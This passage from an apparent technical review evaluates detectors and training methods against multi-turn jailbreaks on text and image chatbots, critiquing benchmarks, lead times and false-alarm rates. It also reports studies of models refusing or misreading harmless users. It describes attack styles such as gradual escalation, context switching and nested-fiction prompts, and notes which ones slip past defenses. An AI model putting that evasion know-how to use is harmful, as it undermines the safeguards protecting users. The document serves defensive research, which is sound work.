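CUSUM has the kind of mathematical guarantee that TRIAD lacks. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes the problem CUSUM solves, which is to detect quickly, and with few false alarms, that observations have switched from one distribution to another at an unknown time. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM minimizes the worst-case detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the distributions before and after the change are known. At each step, CUSUM must add the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the observation's probability under the distribution after the change divided by its probability under the distribution before it.

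SafeDream does not meet these conditions. Nobody knows the distribution of risk scores in an unfamiliar attack, the turns of a conversation depend on each other, and a gradually escalating attack has no single moment of change. The theorem is a reason to try CUSUM on conversations, but it does not guarantee SafeDream's performance.

The choice of κ also departs from the theory. A log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before the change, which pulls the total back to zero. SafeDream subtracts the harmless average, so the steps in a harmless conversation average zero and the total tends to rise. If the log-odds varied independently around κ with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, the average total would be about 1.3 after 5 turns and 5.1 after 50. Longer harmless conversations would therefore cause more false alarms unless the operator set κ somewhat higher. This would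 hardly show in the tests, because conversations in the main benchmark average about five turns.

CUSUM also needs a reliable baseline for normal behavior. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test on long dialogues in which a model's reasoning got worse. Rules developed on one model caught 6 of 18 declining dialogues on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third. The decline began at the first turn, so it was already present in the early turns meant to define normal behavior. SafeDream avoids this problem by taking κ from other conversations, but those have to resemble the ones it will monitor.

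### SafeDream's results

The tests used three collections of multi-turn attacks. XGuard-Train has about 30,700 conversations that teams of AI agents produced by adapting their attacks to the model's replies. SafeDialBench has about 4,000 conversations in English and Chinese, covering seven attack strategies. SafeMTData has about 1,700 conversations that approach a harmful goal through people and things related to it. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic and of similar length, so that SafeDream could not succeed just by recognizing dangerous topics.

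| Benchmark | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Average lead | Lead of TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 0.908 | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns | 0.38 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 0.912 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns | 0.55 turns |
| SafeMTData | 0.915 | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns | 0.31 turns |

TARS had the next-best lead on all three benchmarks. It trains the protected model to refuse attacks, and its first refusal counted as the alarm. Its false positive rate, between 4.2 and 5.9 percent, was lower than SafeDream's. Some of SafeDream's extra lead may therefore come from a more sensitive setting, and a comparison at equal false positive rates would show how much.

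The five stateless guardrails in the study all had negative average leads, from −0.07 to −0.89 turns. For at least one of them, WildGuard, this is partly because the researchers had it classify the model's replies, so it could not correctly flag a harmful reply until the model had written it.

Yan and colleagues also removed parts of SafeDream one at a time and repeated the test on XGuard-Train:

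| Version | Average lead | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeDream | 1.11 | 7.9% | 88.7% |
| No simulated futures | 0.53 | 10.2% | 75.4% |
| Simulated attack futures only | 1.01 | 25.6% | 86.2% |
| No CUSUM | 1.49 | 13.8% | 93.8% |
| No refusal directions | 0.33 | 15.5% | 78.8% |
| No prediction of the next state | 0.30 | 9.8% | 83.0% |

Removing the simulated futures cut the lead time by about half, and comparing attack futures with harmless ones kept false alarms down. CUSUM made alarms later but much rarer. However, removing the simulations must have changed more than the alarm rule. Simulation can only add alarms to those that CUSUM raises, so removing it should have lowered the false positive rate, but the rate rose from 7.9 to 10.2 percent. A likely reason is that the simulations also help train the network that produces the risk scores. If so, the experiment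 shows the combined value of simulation in training and in use.

A separate test shuffled the turns of each conversation. AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.633, so SafeDream depends heavily on the order of turns. A simpler network that processed each turn separately scored only 0.517, close to guessing. Yan and colleagues conclude that features of single turns are not enough to detect these attacks. That is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, which they describe as single-turn classification. The method in that row flags 83.0 percent of attacks and 9.8 percent of harmless conversations, and any score with those rates has an AUROC of at least 0.830 × 0.902 = 0.75. It is therefore uncertain how well a good single-turn detector could do on the same data.

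### How early is early?

The main results use the two-of-three vote among automatic classifiers described in the first section. Yan and colleagues repeated the calculation with stricter and looser definitions of a harmful answer:

| Classifiers that must flag the reply | SafeDream | TARS | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | −1.53 | −2.28 | −3.17 |
| Two of three | 1.11 | 0.38 | −0.53 |
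| All three | 1.54 | 0.81 | −0.12 |

SafeDream gives the earliest warning under every definition, but if one classifier's flag is enough to count an answer as harmful, its average alarm comes a turn and a half after the first harmful answer. The alarms are the same in each row. On average, the first classifier to flag a reply did so about 2.6 turns before a second one, and SafeDream raised its alarm between the two. Some early flags are surely mistakes, since a single classifier errs more often than a majority, but others may mark answers that already gave the attacker part of what they wanted.

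The harmless conversations make this problem worse. The researchers discarded and rewrote any conversation in which even one classifier flagged a turn, so none contains a questionable reply, while the attacks often contain one before the alarm. A detector could therefore do well by noticing that the model had begun to give questionable answers. This would still be useful, but is different from recognizing an attack while every answer is harmless. A fairer test would include harmless conversations that one classifier had flagged by mistake, because a real service would have to handle those too.

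The formula for the average lead also does not specify how to count the attacks that SafeDream missed, about 11 percent of those in XGuard-Train.

The tests are at novelty level 1. The researchers divided each benchmark into five parts, trained SafeDream on four and tested it on the fifth, so the same attack methods appeared in training and testing. They acknowledge that SafeDream may need retraining for unseen attack families. The simulated attacks have the same limitation, because SafeDream assembles them from messages in known attacks. All the tests used the same target model. An operator would have to find another model's refusal directions and retrain the Transformer to protect that model.

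### Human attackers and real conversations

A language model wrote all the harmless conversations in SafeDream's tests, and AI agents wrote the attacks in its main benchmark. Experiments with *Conf-Guard* suggest that such data can make detection look much easier than it is. Conf-Guard combines an existing guardrail's score with a measure of how far the current message lies from known harmless ones. Its developers tested a setting in which it decides before the model replies, using a threshold that stopped 5 percent of harmless conversations. On four machine-made test sets, between 1.9 and 11.5 percent of attacks got past the first malicious message. On two sets with attack messages by human testers and harmless conversations from real chatbot users, 58.4 and 61.6 percent did.

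The human sets changed both the attacks and the harmless conversations, so the experiment does not show which change made detection harder. Conf-Guard is also a different detector from SafeDream. Still, a gap this large is a strong reason to test early warning on human conversations before relying on SafeDream's 8 percent false positive rate.

Conf-Guard's main contribution is its method of setting the threshold. An operator collects n attack conversations, marks the turn by which each should have ended, and chooses the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time:

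share of example attacks stopped in time ≥ (n + 1)/n × γ

The theorem then guarantees that the detector will stop a new attack in time with probability at least γ. With 60 examples and a target of 90 percent, the required share is 91.5 percent, or 55 of the 60. With 15 examples and a target of 95 percent, the required share would be more than 100 percent, so the only allowed threshold halts every conversation at the start. That threshold satisfies the guarantee because the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms.

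The guarantee requires new attacks to resemble the examples, a condition called exchangeability. The developers deliberately broke this condition by calibrating the threshold on some attack strategies and testing it on others. The guaranteed detection rate still held in most cases, but not all. This is one of the few text experiments in this section designed to test unfamiliar methods, at level 2 or 3 depending on how much the strategies had in common.

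### Memory without a forecast

Other stateful detectors use earlier turns without predicting later ones. *DeepContext*, from the security company Highflame, converts each turn into an embedding and passes it to a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of 2,048 numbers and updates it after every turn:

h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_{t−1} + z_t · (new content)

The network learns to compute z_t, a number between 0 and 1 for each part of the memory, from the current turn and the stored memory. A small z_t preserves old evidence. If z_t stayed at 0.2, about 13 percent of a stored value would remain after nine more turns. A classifier then combines the memory with the current embedding, so a blatant request still stands out after a long innocent conversation. The whole calculation takes about 19 milliseconds per turn.

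Highflame trained the system on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. It flagged 83 percent of the attacks (recall), and 86 percent of its alarms were correct (precision). This implies about 28 false alarms among the harmless conversations, or a false positive rate of 3.5 percent. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of the nine other systems.

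Llama Guard 4, a stateless guardrail, had an F1 score of 0.51 when it read the last five turns and 0.42 when it read the whole conversation. The other three language models in this comparison did no better with the full text either. The developers suggest that a long innocent introduction dilutes the evidence of an attack.

DeepContext raised its alarms after 4.24 turns on average. The study did not record when the attacks succeeded, so this average does not show how many turns before success the alarms came, or whether they came in time. Each system's average also covers only the attacks it caught. Qwen3Guard had a lower average, 3.12 turns, but flagged only 36 percent of the attacks, probably the most obvious ones.

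The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, which raises the same doubt as in the image experiments. Half of the harmless examples tested instruction following or the use of software functions, which look quite unlike attacks. The attacks were also longer, with a median of seven turns against four, so a network that counted turns would have an advantage. At least two of the six attack collections also supplied training data, though not the same conversations. The results for those two are at level 1, and without separate results for each collection, the overall score shows little about new families.

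*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs*, by Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), describes G-Guard, which represents the conversation as a graph. The points are the user's messages and the people, objects and concepts they mention. Lines connect messages to the entities they mention, and entities to each other. If a user names a dangerous substance in the first message and later calls it "it", the graph can preserve the connection. A neural network designed for graphs then classifies the latest message. G-Guard also searches a database of short, labeled questions for the one most similar to the conversation and adds it to the graph as a hint.

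All the test attacks came from one method, ActorAttack. G-Guard's accuracy was 1.00 on conversations based on HarmBench, 0.76 on those based on JailbreakBench and 0.96 on those based on questions ChatGPT wrote. The HarmBench set seems to have contained only attacks, since every system's accuracy on it equals its recall. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of G-Guard's ability, because a filter that flagged everything would also score 1.00.

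Without the database, accuracy fell to 0.53 on JailbreakBench and 0.80 on the ChatGPT set. Much of G-Guard's success therefore depended on the labeled questions, which came from the same sources as the test attacks: HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o. If the database contained the question an attack was made from, G-Guard could look up the attacker's goal. A test with a database from unrelated sources would show how much this helped. Huang and colleagues call G-Guard's effectiveness against unseen attacks uncertain, and they did not measure how far in advance it warns of an attack.

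Experiments that change only whether the detector reads earlier turns give better evidence that those turns help. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared a detector that read only the current user message with the same detector reading all the user's messages so far. Reading the earlier messages lowered the share of missed attacks from 6.3 to 4.2 percent and the false positive rate from 51 to 22 percent, which is still far too high for a public service.

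*SpecGuard* checks each conversation against ten written rules. Four apply to a single turn, and the other six link two consecutive turns, such as a harmful goal in one and practical help toward it in the next. The researchers tested the four single-turn rules alone and then all ten, using the same extracted facts each time. On SafeMTData, the two-turn rules caught 184 more of the 1,680 attacks and caused 5 more false alarms among 1,154 harmless conversations. On the English part of SafeDialBench, they caught 172 more of 2,005 attacks, with 14 more false alarms.

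Every SpecGuard rule requires evidence from the model's own answer, so the system cannot forecast an attack. Instead, it holds back each reply until it passes the rules. This prevents harm as effectively as a warning at the same turn, but the service must generate the reply first, and the check delays it. With all ten rules, SpecGuard had an average AUROC of 0.964 on the two parts of SafeDialBench, compared with 0.912 for SafeDream. However, the SafeDream figure comes from the SafeDream paper, which used different harmless conversations, so the comparison does not show which system is better.

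In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that classifies a conversation as a whole. It reached an F1 score of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations, 0.07 above Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the systems they compared it with. The detector could help a company review its records, but the score doesn't show whether it would have raised an alarm before the harmful answer.

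### Stopping an answer partway

An alarm can also come after the model has started to answer but before it has given anything useful. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the model's hidden states as it writes each token (a word or part of a word). The researchers found that at the end of the prompt, the hidden states for disguised requests often look much like those for harmless ones. As the model writes its answer, they move toward those for openly harmful requests, because the answer must be plain to be useful even when the request is disguised.

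TrajGuard measures this movement with the Mahalanobis distance, which TRIAD also uses, but it has two reference points. One is the average of 8,000 harmless instructions and the other the average of 10,000 malicious ones. The risk at each token is

risk = distance from the harmless average − distance from the malicious average

TrajGuard smooths this value over recent tokens and averages it over eight layers. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses generation and a language model checks whether the partial answer is safe. If it is judged safe, TrajGuard resets the risk score to zero and generation continues.

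The researchers tried twelve attacks on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success with TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 5% |

On a newer model with 32 billion parameters, attacks succeeded 5 percent of the time on average. TrajGuard intercepted most attacks after 18 to 33 tokens, but it took about 86 to intercept DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fictional stories. DeepInception also remained among the most successful attacks, along with requests in code. If users can watch the answer appear, they may have read several sentences before TrajGuard stops it.

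The reference points came from plain instructions, so the twelve attacks were new to that part of the system, roughly at level 3. But the researchers chose the eight layers using other jailbreaks, which shared no prompts or templates with the test. Only one of the twelve attacks, ActorAttack, spreads a request over several turns. Its success rate with TrajGuard in place was between 5 and 14 percent.

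In an experiment on Vicuna, TrajGuard wrongly interrupted about 1 percent of harmless requests with the judge and 18.4 percent with distance alone, even though the distance measure included a malicious reference point. This is another reason to doubt that TRIAD could rely on distance from ordinary data without a second check. The number of tokens required for an alarm involves the same tradeoff as CUSUM's threshold. Acting on a single token raised false positives from 1.5 to 8.9 percent, while waiting for five doubled the attack success rate to 10 percent.

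### Sudden and gradual drift

TRIAD raises an alarm only if a conversation moves away from ordinary ones at an increasing speed. Survival analysis can test whether such movement predicts failure, and Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) did this for a different kind of failure in *Time-to-Inconsistency*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and challenged its answers for up to eight turns with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert who disagreed. A conversation failed when the model first gave a wrong answer. None of the failures involved harmful content.

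The data covered 36,951 turns with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1. The researchers measured sudden drift by comparing the embeddings of two consecutive user messages, and added these values up to measure gradual drift:

sudden drift at turn t = 1 − cos(e_{t−1}, e_t)

cumulative drift at turn t = sum of the sudden drift up to turn t

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so repeating a message adds no drift. Sudden drift was associated with a much higher risk of failure. For GPT-4o, a one-unit rise in sudden drift multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. Cumulative drift was associated with a lower risk. In a second type of model, it increased the expected time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. The authors attribute this to models adapting to gradual changes in a conversation.

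These results have other possible explanations. The pressure came from eight fixed message templates, so the drift between two messages depended mostly on which templates followed each other. A large value may just reflect a particularly persuasive message. Cumulative drift could also look protective because of how the researchers calculated it. The second type of model uses one summary of drift per conversation, and if that summary stops at the failure, longer conversations automatically have larger totals. The paper's results are also inconsistent. In another analysis, the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift is the high-risk group, with a median survival of 4.2 turns compared with nearly 8 for the low-risk group.

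The study also compared kinds of survival model. Cox models, the kind TRIAD uses, ranked conversations by risk almost as well as accelerated failure time models, but their probabilities were much less accurate, with an average squared error of 0.34 against about 0.18. One reason is that a Cox model assumes a given amount of drift always multiplies the hazard by the same factor, but tests showed that the effect of sudden drift changed over the conversation.

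With an accelerated failure time model, Li and colleagues built the kind of forecast that TRIAD's algorithm leaves out. At each turn, their monitor estimates the chance of failure within the next two:

risk = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

If the chance of surviving past turn 3 is 80 percent and past turn 5 is 60 percent, a conversation that has finished turn 3 without a failure has a 25 percent risk of failing in turn 4 or 5. The monitor warned before failure in 76 percent of the 88 test conversations that failed, with a median lead of two turns, and gave false alarms in 19 percent of the 52 that didn't. A simple threshold on drift did worse, warning before 62 percent of failures and giving false alarms in 32 percent of the other conversations. Forecasts of this kind can therefore work when most conversations fail, as 63 percent did here. Attacks on a public service are far rarer, so at a false alarm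 rate of 19 percent, false warnings would far outnumber real ones.

Given the finding on drift, TRIAD should not rely on gradual movement meaning the same thing in every conversation. A model under pressure to change a correct answer may recover as the conversation goes on, whereas gradual escalation worked well against GPT-4o in the experiment described in the first section. An operator would have to estimate the effect of drift from real attacks, and sudden and gradual drift might need separate coefficients.

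## Experiments on conversations that mix images and text

Very few experiments test a defense on attacks that use both multiple turns and images. MMDS, the main dataset for training and testing detectors of such attacks, has 4,484 conversations, but only 756 of them are original attacks. Newer datasets cover other problems. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) includes 1.5 million labeled items, but each has at most one image, one request and one answer. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) includes 195 conversations with pictures, but the users in them mean no harm.

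### A guardrail that reads the whole conversation

Huang and colleagues built MMDS to train LLaVAShield, a guardrail for conversations with images. They defined eight kinds of harm and divided them into 60 subcategories. A language model expanded handwritten examples, one per subcategory, into 348 harmful goals. A program then turned the goals into conversations. One model wrote the user's messages and supplied pictures, a second model replied, and a third rated the replies for harm.

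Human annotators then labeled the user's side and the assistant's side of each attack separately as safe or unsafe, and recorded which dimension the attack violated. The researchers added 2,000 harmless conversations from MMDU-45k, a collection of conversations about pictures. The other 1,728 conversations are altered copies. In some copies of attacks, safe answers replace the harmful ones, so that LLaVAShield can learn that an attack may fail. Other copies leave out one side of the conversation, and others change the safety policy so that the conversation no longer violates it.

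LLaVAShield is an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 4,045 of these conversations. It takes as input a written policy listing the dimensions currently in force, followed by the whole conversation. Numbering the pictures helps it connect a later message with an earlier picture. For both the user and the assistant, it produces a rating, a list of violated dimensions and an explanation.

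An operator can therefore change the policy without retraining. To test this, the researchers took 50 conversations that both LLaVAShield and GPT-5-mini had flagged, and removed the violated dimensions from the policy. LLaVAShield flagged none of them under the new policy, while GPT-5-mini still flagged the user in 30 percent and the assistant in 34 percent. LLaVAShield had an advantage because its training included examples of this kind.

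The main test used 330 conversations:

| System | Attacking users flagged | F1, user | Harmful assistants flagged | F1, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield | 91.8% | 0.96 | 87.6% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.6% | 0.75 | 64.3% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 0.64 | 48.8% | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.6% | 0.14 | 17.1% | 0.28 |

Llama Guard 4 can read conversations that contain several images, but it flagged only 13 of the 170 attacking users.

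LLaVAShield flagged none of the 160 harmless users, but none of the 12 other systems tested on users flagged more than one. The harmless conversations were apparently easy to recognize, and MMDU-45k was not designed to include people who ask about a sensitive subject for a good reason. With only 160 cases, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 2 percent.

Rating the assistant is a harder test because in at least 41 of the conversations, the user was attacking but the assistant's answers were safe. A detector could not rate these correctly by recognizing the style of an attack. LLaVAShield's scores imply that it wrongly flagged the assistant in only 3 of the 201 conversations where the assistant was safe, so it must do more than distinguish MMDU-45k conversations from those made by the attack program.

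The same program produced the test and training attacks, so the test attacks are at level 1 on the scale of novelty. The 756 attacks share 348 goals, so a test attack can have the same goal as a training attack unless the data is split by goal.

These scores don't show whether LLaVAShield would flag an attack in time to stop it. It judged finished conversations, including the assistant's answers. An operator could run it after every user message, before the model replies, and the training examples that omit the assistant's replies might help it do this. But the test did not record the turn at which LLaVAShield would first have flagged each attack, so there is no equivalent of SafeDream's detection lead.

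### How far the generalization goes

Huang and colleagues also claim "strong generalization", which they tested on MM-SafetyBench and VLGuard. Both consist of single prompts with an image, so the tests measured generalization from conversations to simpler inputs, the reverse of level 4.

On MM-SafetyBench, LLaVAShield flagged 97.6 percent of unsafe prompts, about twice as many as GPT-5-mini. But the researchers reported only recall for this test, which does not measure false alarms. On VLGuard, which includes harmless inputs, LLaVAShield's F1 score was 0.91, against 0.86 for GPT-5-mini. However, LLaVAShield's accuracy, recall and precision together imply that it flagged about 35 percent of the harmless inputs. GPT-5-mini flagged about 2 percent. LLaVAShield's high recall on unfamiliar data therefore came with many false alarms, which its MMDS results had given no reason to expect.

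Another team's results also suggest that LLaVAShield generalizes unevenly. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports these F1 scores:

| Test collection | LLaVAShield | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMDS, user | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| MMDS, assistant | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| VLSBench | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BeaverTails-V | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
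| SPA-VL | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

On the last two collections, LLaVAShield did no better than Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model of similar size. Its near-perfect scores on MM-SafetyBench and VLSBench are hard to interpret because both contain only unsafe requests, according to Wang and colleagues. The SingGuard team warns that guardrails trained on jailbreak templates score near the maximum on such benchmarks, so a high average can hide overfitting.

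The largest version of Ant Group's own guardrail, also called SingGuard, scored 0.99 on users and 0.90 on assistants in MMDS. Its training data included the training part of MMDS, and no system without that data scored above about 0.80 on either side. Training on conversations from this program clearly helps to detect others from the same program, but only a test on conversations from a different program would show how much it helps there.

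### Missed danger and refused users

MTMCS-Bench provides such conversations, although Liu and colleagues used it to test models' own behavior rather than separate detectors. They wrote two types of three-turn conversation about 752 everyday photographs. In the first type, escalation, the danger becomes clear only in the last message, as in the cliff conversation. In the second, context switch, the user states a harmful aim at the start and then asks questions that would otherwise be innocent.

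Every unsafe conversation has a safe version with the same photograph and a similar structure, so a model can't succeed by recognizing a dataset's style, as detectors for single image-and-text prompts sometimes could. The full benchmark has 12,032 conversations, but many are repeats with slightly altered photographs.

Context-switch conversations give a detector more opportunity to warn early than escalating ones like the cliff conversation do. The detector could flag the conversation at the first turn, and after that it only has to keep a record of what the user wanted.

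The benchmark measures whether a model understands the user's intent with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-5-mini then rates the model's replies from 1 to 5, for safety in the unsafe conversations and for helpfulness in the safe ones. These are some of the results for escalation:

| Model | Safe intent recognized | Unsafe intent recognized | Safety | Helpfulness |
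|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.5% | 74.8% | 3.40 | 3.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.3% | 82.7% | 4.32 | 3.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.4% | 49.0% | 2.42 | 3.59 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 81.3% | 24.6% | 2.48 | 3.30 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest helpfulness of all 15 models, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest safety. Claude missed fewer harmful intentions than GPT-5.2 but misread about three times as many harmless ones. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

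A model can be both safe and helpful. In context-switch conversations, GPT-5.2 had the highest helpfulness of any model (4.15), tied for the highest safety (4.50), and recognized 94 percent of the unsafe intentions. The conflict between safety and helpfulness may therefore come largely from uncertainty about what the user wants, which is greatest in escalating conversations. Claude did not benefit in the same way, and its helpfulness in context-switch conversations was only 2.75.

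Liu and colleagues also added five existing defenses to Qwen3-VL-8B. Defensive Prompt Patch, which adds a written safety instruction, worked best. In escalating conversations, it raised the safety score from 2.42 to 3.74 and left helpfulness almost unchanged. In context-switch conversations, it raised safety from 2.87 to 4.05 and helpfulness from 3.65 to 3.84. These results are better than the researchers' conclusion that defenses transfer poorly would suggest.

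With the same instruction, the model recognized 54 percent of unsafe intentions in context-switch conversations, down from 76 percent. The researchers infer that the instruction made the model more cautious without improving its understanding of users. Immune, a defense that uses a second model to steer word choice, had a clearer drawback. In context-switch conversations, it raised safety to 3.53 but cut helpfulness to 2.77.

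This experiment is the closest to level 4 because these defenses were designed for single prompts. It shows that a simple instruction can make replies safer in an unfamiliar format. It doesn't test early warning, since the defenses change the replies without raising an alarm.

### Training the model to refuse

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, trained the protected model itself. Their dataset, MINT-Safe, contains 11,270 conversations that AI agents produced, with about four turns and one or two pictures each. The researchers kept a conversation only if several judge models all approved it. Human annotators checked a tenth of the data and agreed with 86 percent of the judgments.

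The training method, TAD-Align, has two stages. The model first learns from 500 single questions with pictures, mostly examples of when and how to refuse. It then goes through reinforcement learning on about 7,000 of the conversations. For each one, it generates eight versions of its replies, and a larger model scores every turn for safety and helpfulness. The reward gives more weight to turns where the safety scores vary between versions:

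U_t = (variance of the safety scores at turn t) · exp(−average safety score at turn t)

α_t = exp(U_t) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

reward = Σ_t α_t · (0.1 · helpfulness_t + safety_t)

The reasoning is that training can make the most difference on turns that have both safe and unsafe versions, because the model's behavior on those turns is not settled.

Suppose a conversation has three turns with eight replies at each, and a reply scores 1 if it is safe and 0 if not. All the replies are safe at turn 1, half at turn 2, and none at turn 3. The variances are 0, 0.25 and 0, so U is 0, 0.15 and 0. Turn 2 gets a weight of about 37 percent and the other two about 32 percent each. The weighting makes little difference on this two-point scale, although a scale with more points could widen the gap between the weights.

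The example also shows a flaw, because turn 3 is the most dangerous but gets no more weight than turn 1. Zhu and colleagues expect the exponential factor to handle consistently unsafe turns, but when every version has the same score, the factor has no effect because it multiplies a variance of zero.

The main result is a reduction of more than 10 percent in attack success. On SafeMT, a benchmark of conversations with images, the success rate against Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 48.9 to 28.1 percent in eight-turn conversations. On MMSafe-PO, only a small part of which consists of conversations, it fell from 14.6 to 12.0 percent.

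Training on SPA-VL, an older dataset of single prompts, reduced attack success on SafeMT almost as much as TAD-Align did, to 30.9 percent. The two differed more in helpfulness. Excluding ties, GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers more helpful than the original model's in 63 percent of comparisons after TAD-Align, but in only 33 percent after training on SPA-VL. On PHTest, a test of excessive refusals, TAD-Align lowered the share of harmless requests that LLaVA-NeXT refused from 17.0 to 12.8 percent, so the model had evidently not just learned to refuse more often.

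The researchers tested the two training stages separately and together, and the combination generally worked best. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the turn weights, which may be small, judging by the example. A comparison with a model trained with equal weights for every turn would measure that effect.

The tests were only partly independent of the training data. The harmful goals in MINT-Safe came from three existing datasets, including JailBreakV-28K, and one of the tests was a small version of JailBreakV-28K. SafeMT is a separate benchmark, but some of the same researchers built it. Zhu and colleagues say the model's robustness to deliberate attacks is unverified.

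If this kind of training works, the model refuses before it gives a harmful answer. The operator gets no warning and would have to monitor the refusals, as Yan and colleagues did when comparing SafeDream with TARS.

### Checking an answer in pieces

Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, check the model's answer instead. Their framework is called MJAD-MLLMs, and its defense, FragGuard, cuts a finished answer into pieces of a fixed length. Three language models (o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 70B) rate the harmfulness of every piece. The overall score is the highest of all the ratings:

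T = max over models j and pieces k of T_{j,k}

If T exceeds a threshold, the user receives a refusal instead of the answer. The purpose of cutting up the answer is to expose a short harmful passage that a long harmless text might hide. The researchers compared this with having the three models rate the answer as a whole. The table gives attack success rates:

| Protected model | No defense | Whole answer checked | Pieces checked |
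|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 91.5% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 13.5% | 8.1% |

Most of the protection comes from checking the answer at all, and splitting it into pieces adds a few percentage points. In another test, with Mistral-7B in place of o1, attack success against GPT-4o fell to zero. But Mistral-7B was also one of the two models used to judge whether an attack had succeeded. FragGuard had already removed the answers that Mistral-7B rated most harmful, so the zero is partly a result of using the same model in both roles.

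Taking the highest rating makes false alarms more likely. Three models checking ten pieces produce 30 ratings. If each rating had a 1 percent chance of wrongly exceeding the threshold, and the errors were independent, FragGuard would block 26 percent of harmless ten-piece answers. Das and colleagues present one harmless question about one photograph to show that FragGuard doesn't interfere with ordinary use, but a single example can't establish a false positive rate.

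Like SpecGuard, FragGuard checks each answer before the user sees it and does not need to predict anything. It also needs no training on attacks, and it may catch a plainly harmful answer even when the attack is unfamiliar. The experiment tested FragGuard only against the researchers' own attack, so it gives no evidence about other attacks.

The three checkers process only text, not images. If a user in the cliff conversation asked which rock might fail, all three would classify the answer "the one on the left" as harmless. FragGuard could also miss an answer whose pieces are harmful only in combination.

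### What images add to the difficulty

To measure how much images contribute to attacks, Huang and colleagues removed every image from their 756 attack conversations and had the target model answer the same text again. The number of turns with a harm rating of 4 or 5 fell from 652 to 411, and the average rating fell by 0.375 on the five-point scale.

This probably overstates the effect of the pictures. The researchers selected these conversations because the original answers were harmful, so new answers would tend to be less harmful even with the pictures. A fairer comparison would generate new answers both with and without the pictures.

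MTMCS-Bench has a text version of each conversation, in which a written description replaces the photograph. Llama 3.2 90B and Claude Opus 4.5 gave safer replies when given the photograph instead of the description, though Claude's were also less helpful in context-switch conversations. The results for LLaVA-7B depended on the type of conversation.

The 2026 experiments in *DailySafe* test newer models and separate the information in a picture from the difficulty of reading it. In one conversation, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board, later shows the empty board, and asks about preparing tomatoes on it. A safe reply has to mention that the board needs washing. Although the user is not attacking anyone, the model has to connect an earlier event with a later picture, as a detector of multi-turn attacks must also do.

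The 16 models safely handled between 3 percent of conversations (a version of Qwen3-VL-8B) and 93 percent (Claude Opus 5.5). GPT-6 Sol scored less than a percentage point below Claude. Because Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the replies, its small lead is weak evidence that it is safer than GPT-6 Sol, but a judge's bias is unlikely to explain the gap between 3 and 93 percent.

Removing the pictures lowered the safety rate of all 16 models, by up to 41 percentage points. When Deng and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, 14 models did better than with the pictures. The pictures evidently contained information that the models needed, but most models used it better when it was written out. The people who wrote the descriptions may have caused part of the improvement, because their choice of details can draw attention to the danger. GPT-6 Sol did equally well with pictures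 and descriptions, so the difficulty may shrink as models improve.

Spreading the information over several turns mattered much less. When the researchers combined each user's messages and pictures into one request, the average safety rate fell by 1.2 percentage points. Seven models improved and nine got worse. In attacks, by contrast, the arrangement of the turns had a large effect. A harmless user doesn't arrange messages to hide anything, so the model's main difficulty in these conversations is noticing the relevant detail.

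Existing safety methods did little to solve that problem. Deng and colleagues tested five of them on two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. EchoSafe, which gives the model lessons from earlier safety cases, had the best result, raising the safety rate from 6 to 13 percent. Training on VLGuard lowered the safety rate of both versions and reduced the share of helpful conversations to 0.3 percent.

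## Tests with new prompts, strict thresholds and adapting attackers

A detector's developers usually choose the attacks, harmless inputs and threshold for its first test. Other researchers have since run harder tests, mostly with single text prompts. The percentages they measured don't apply directly to long conversations with images, but some of the problems they found do.

### New prompts

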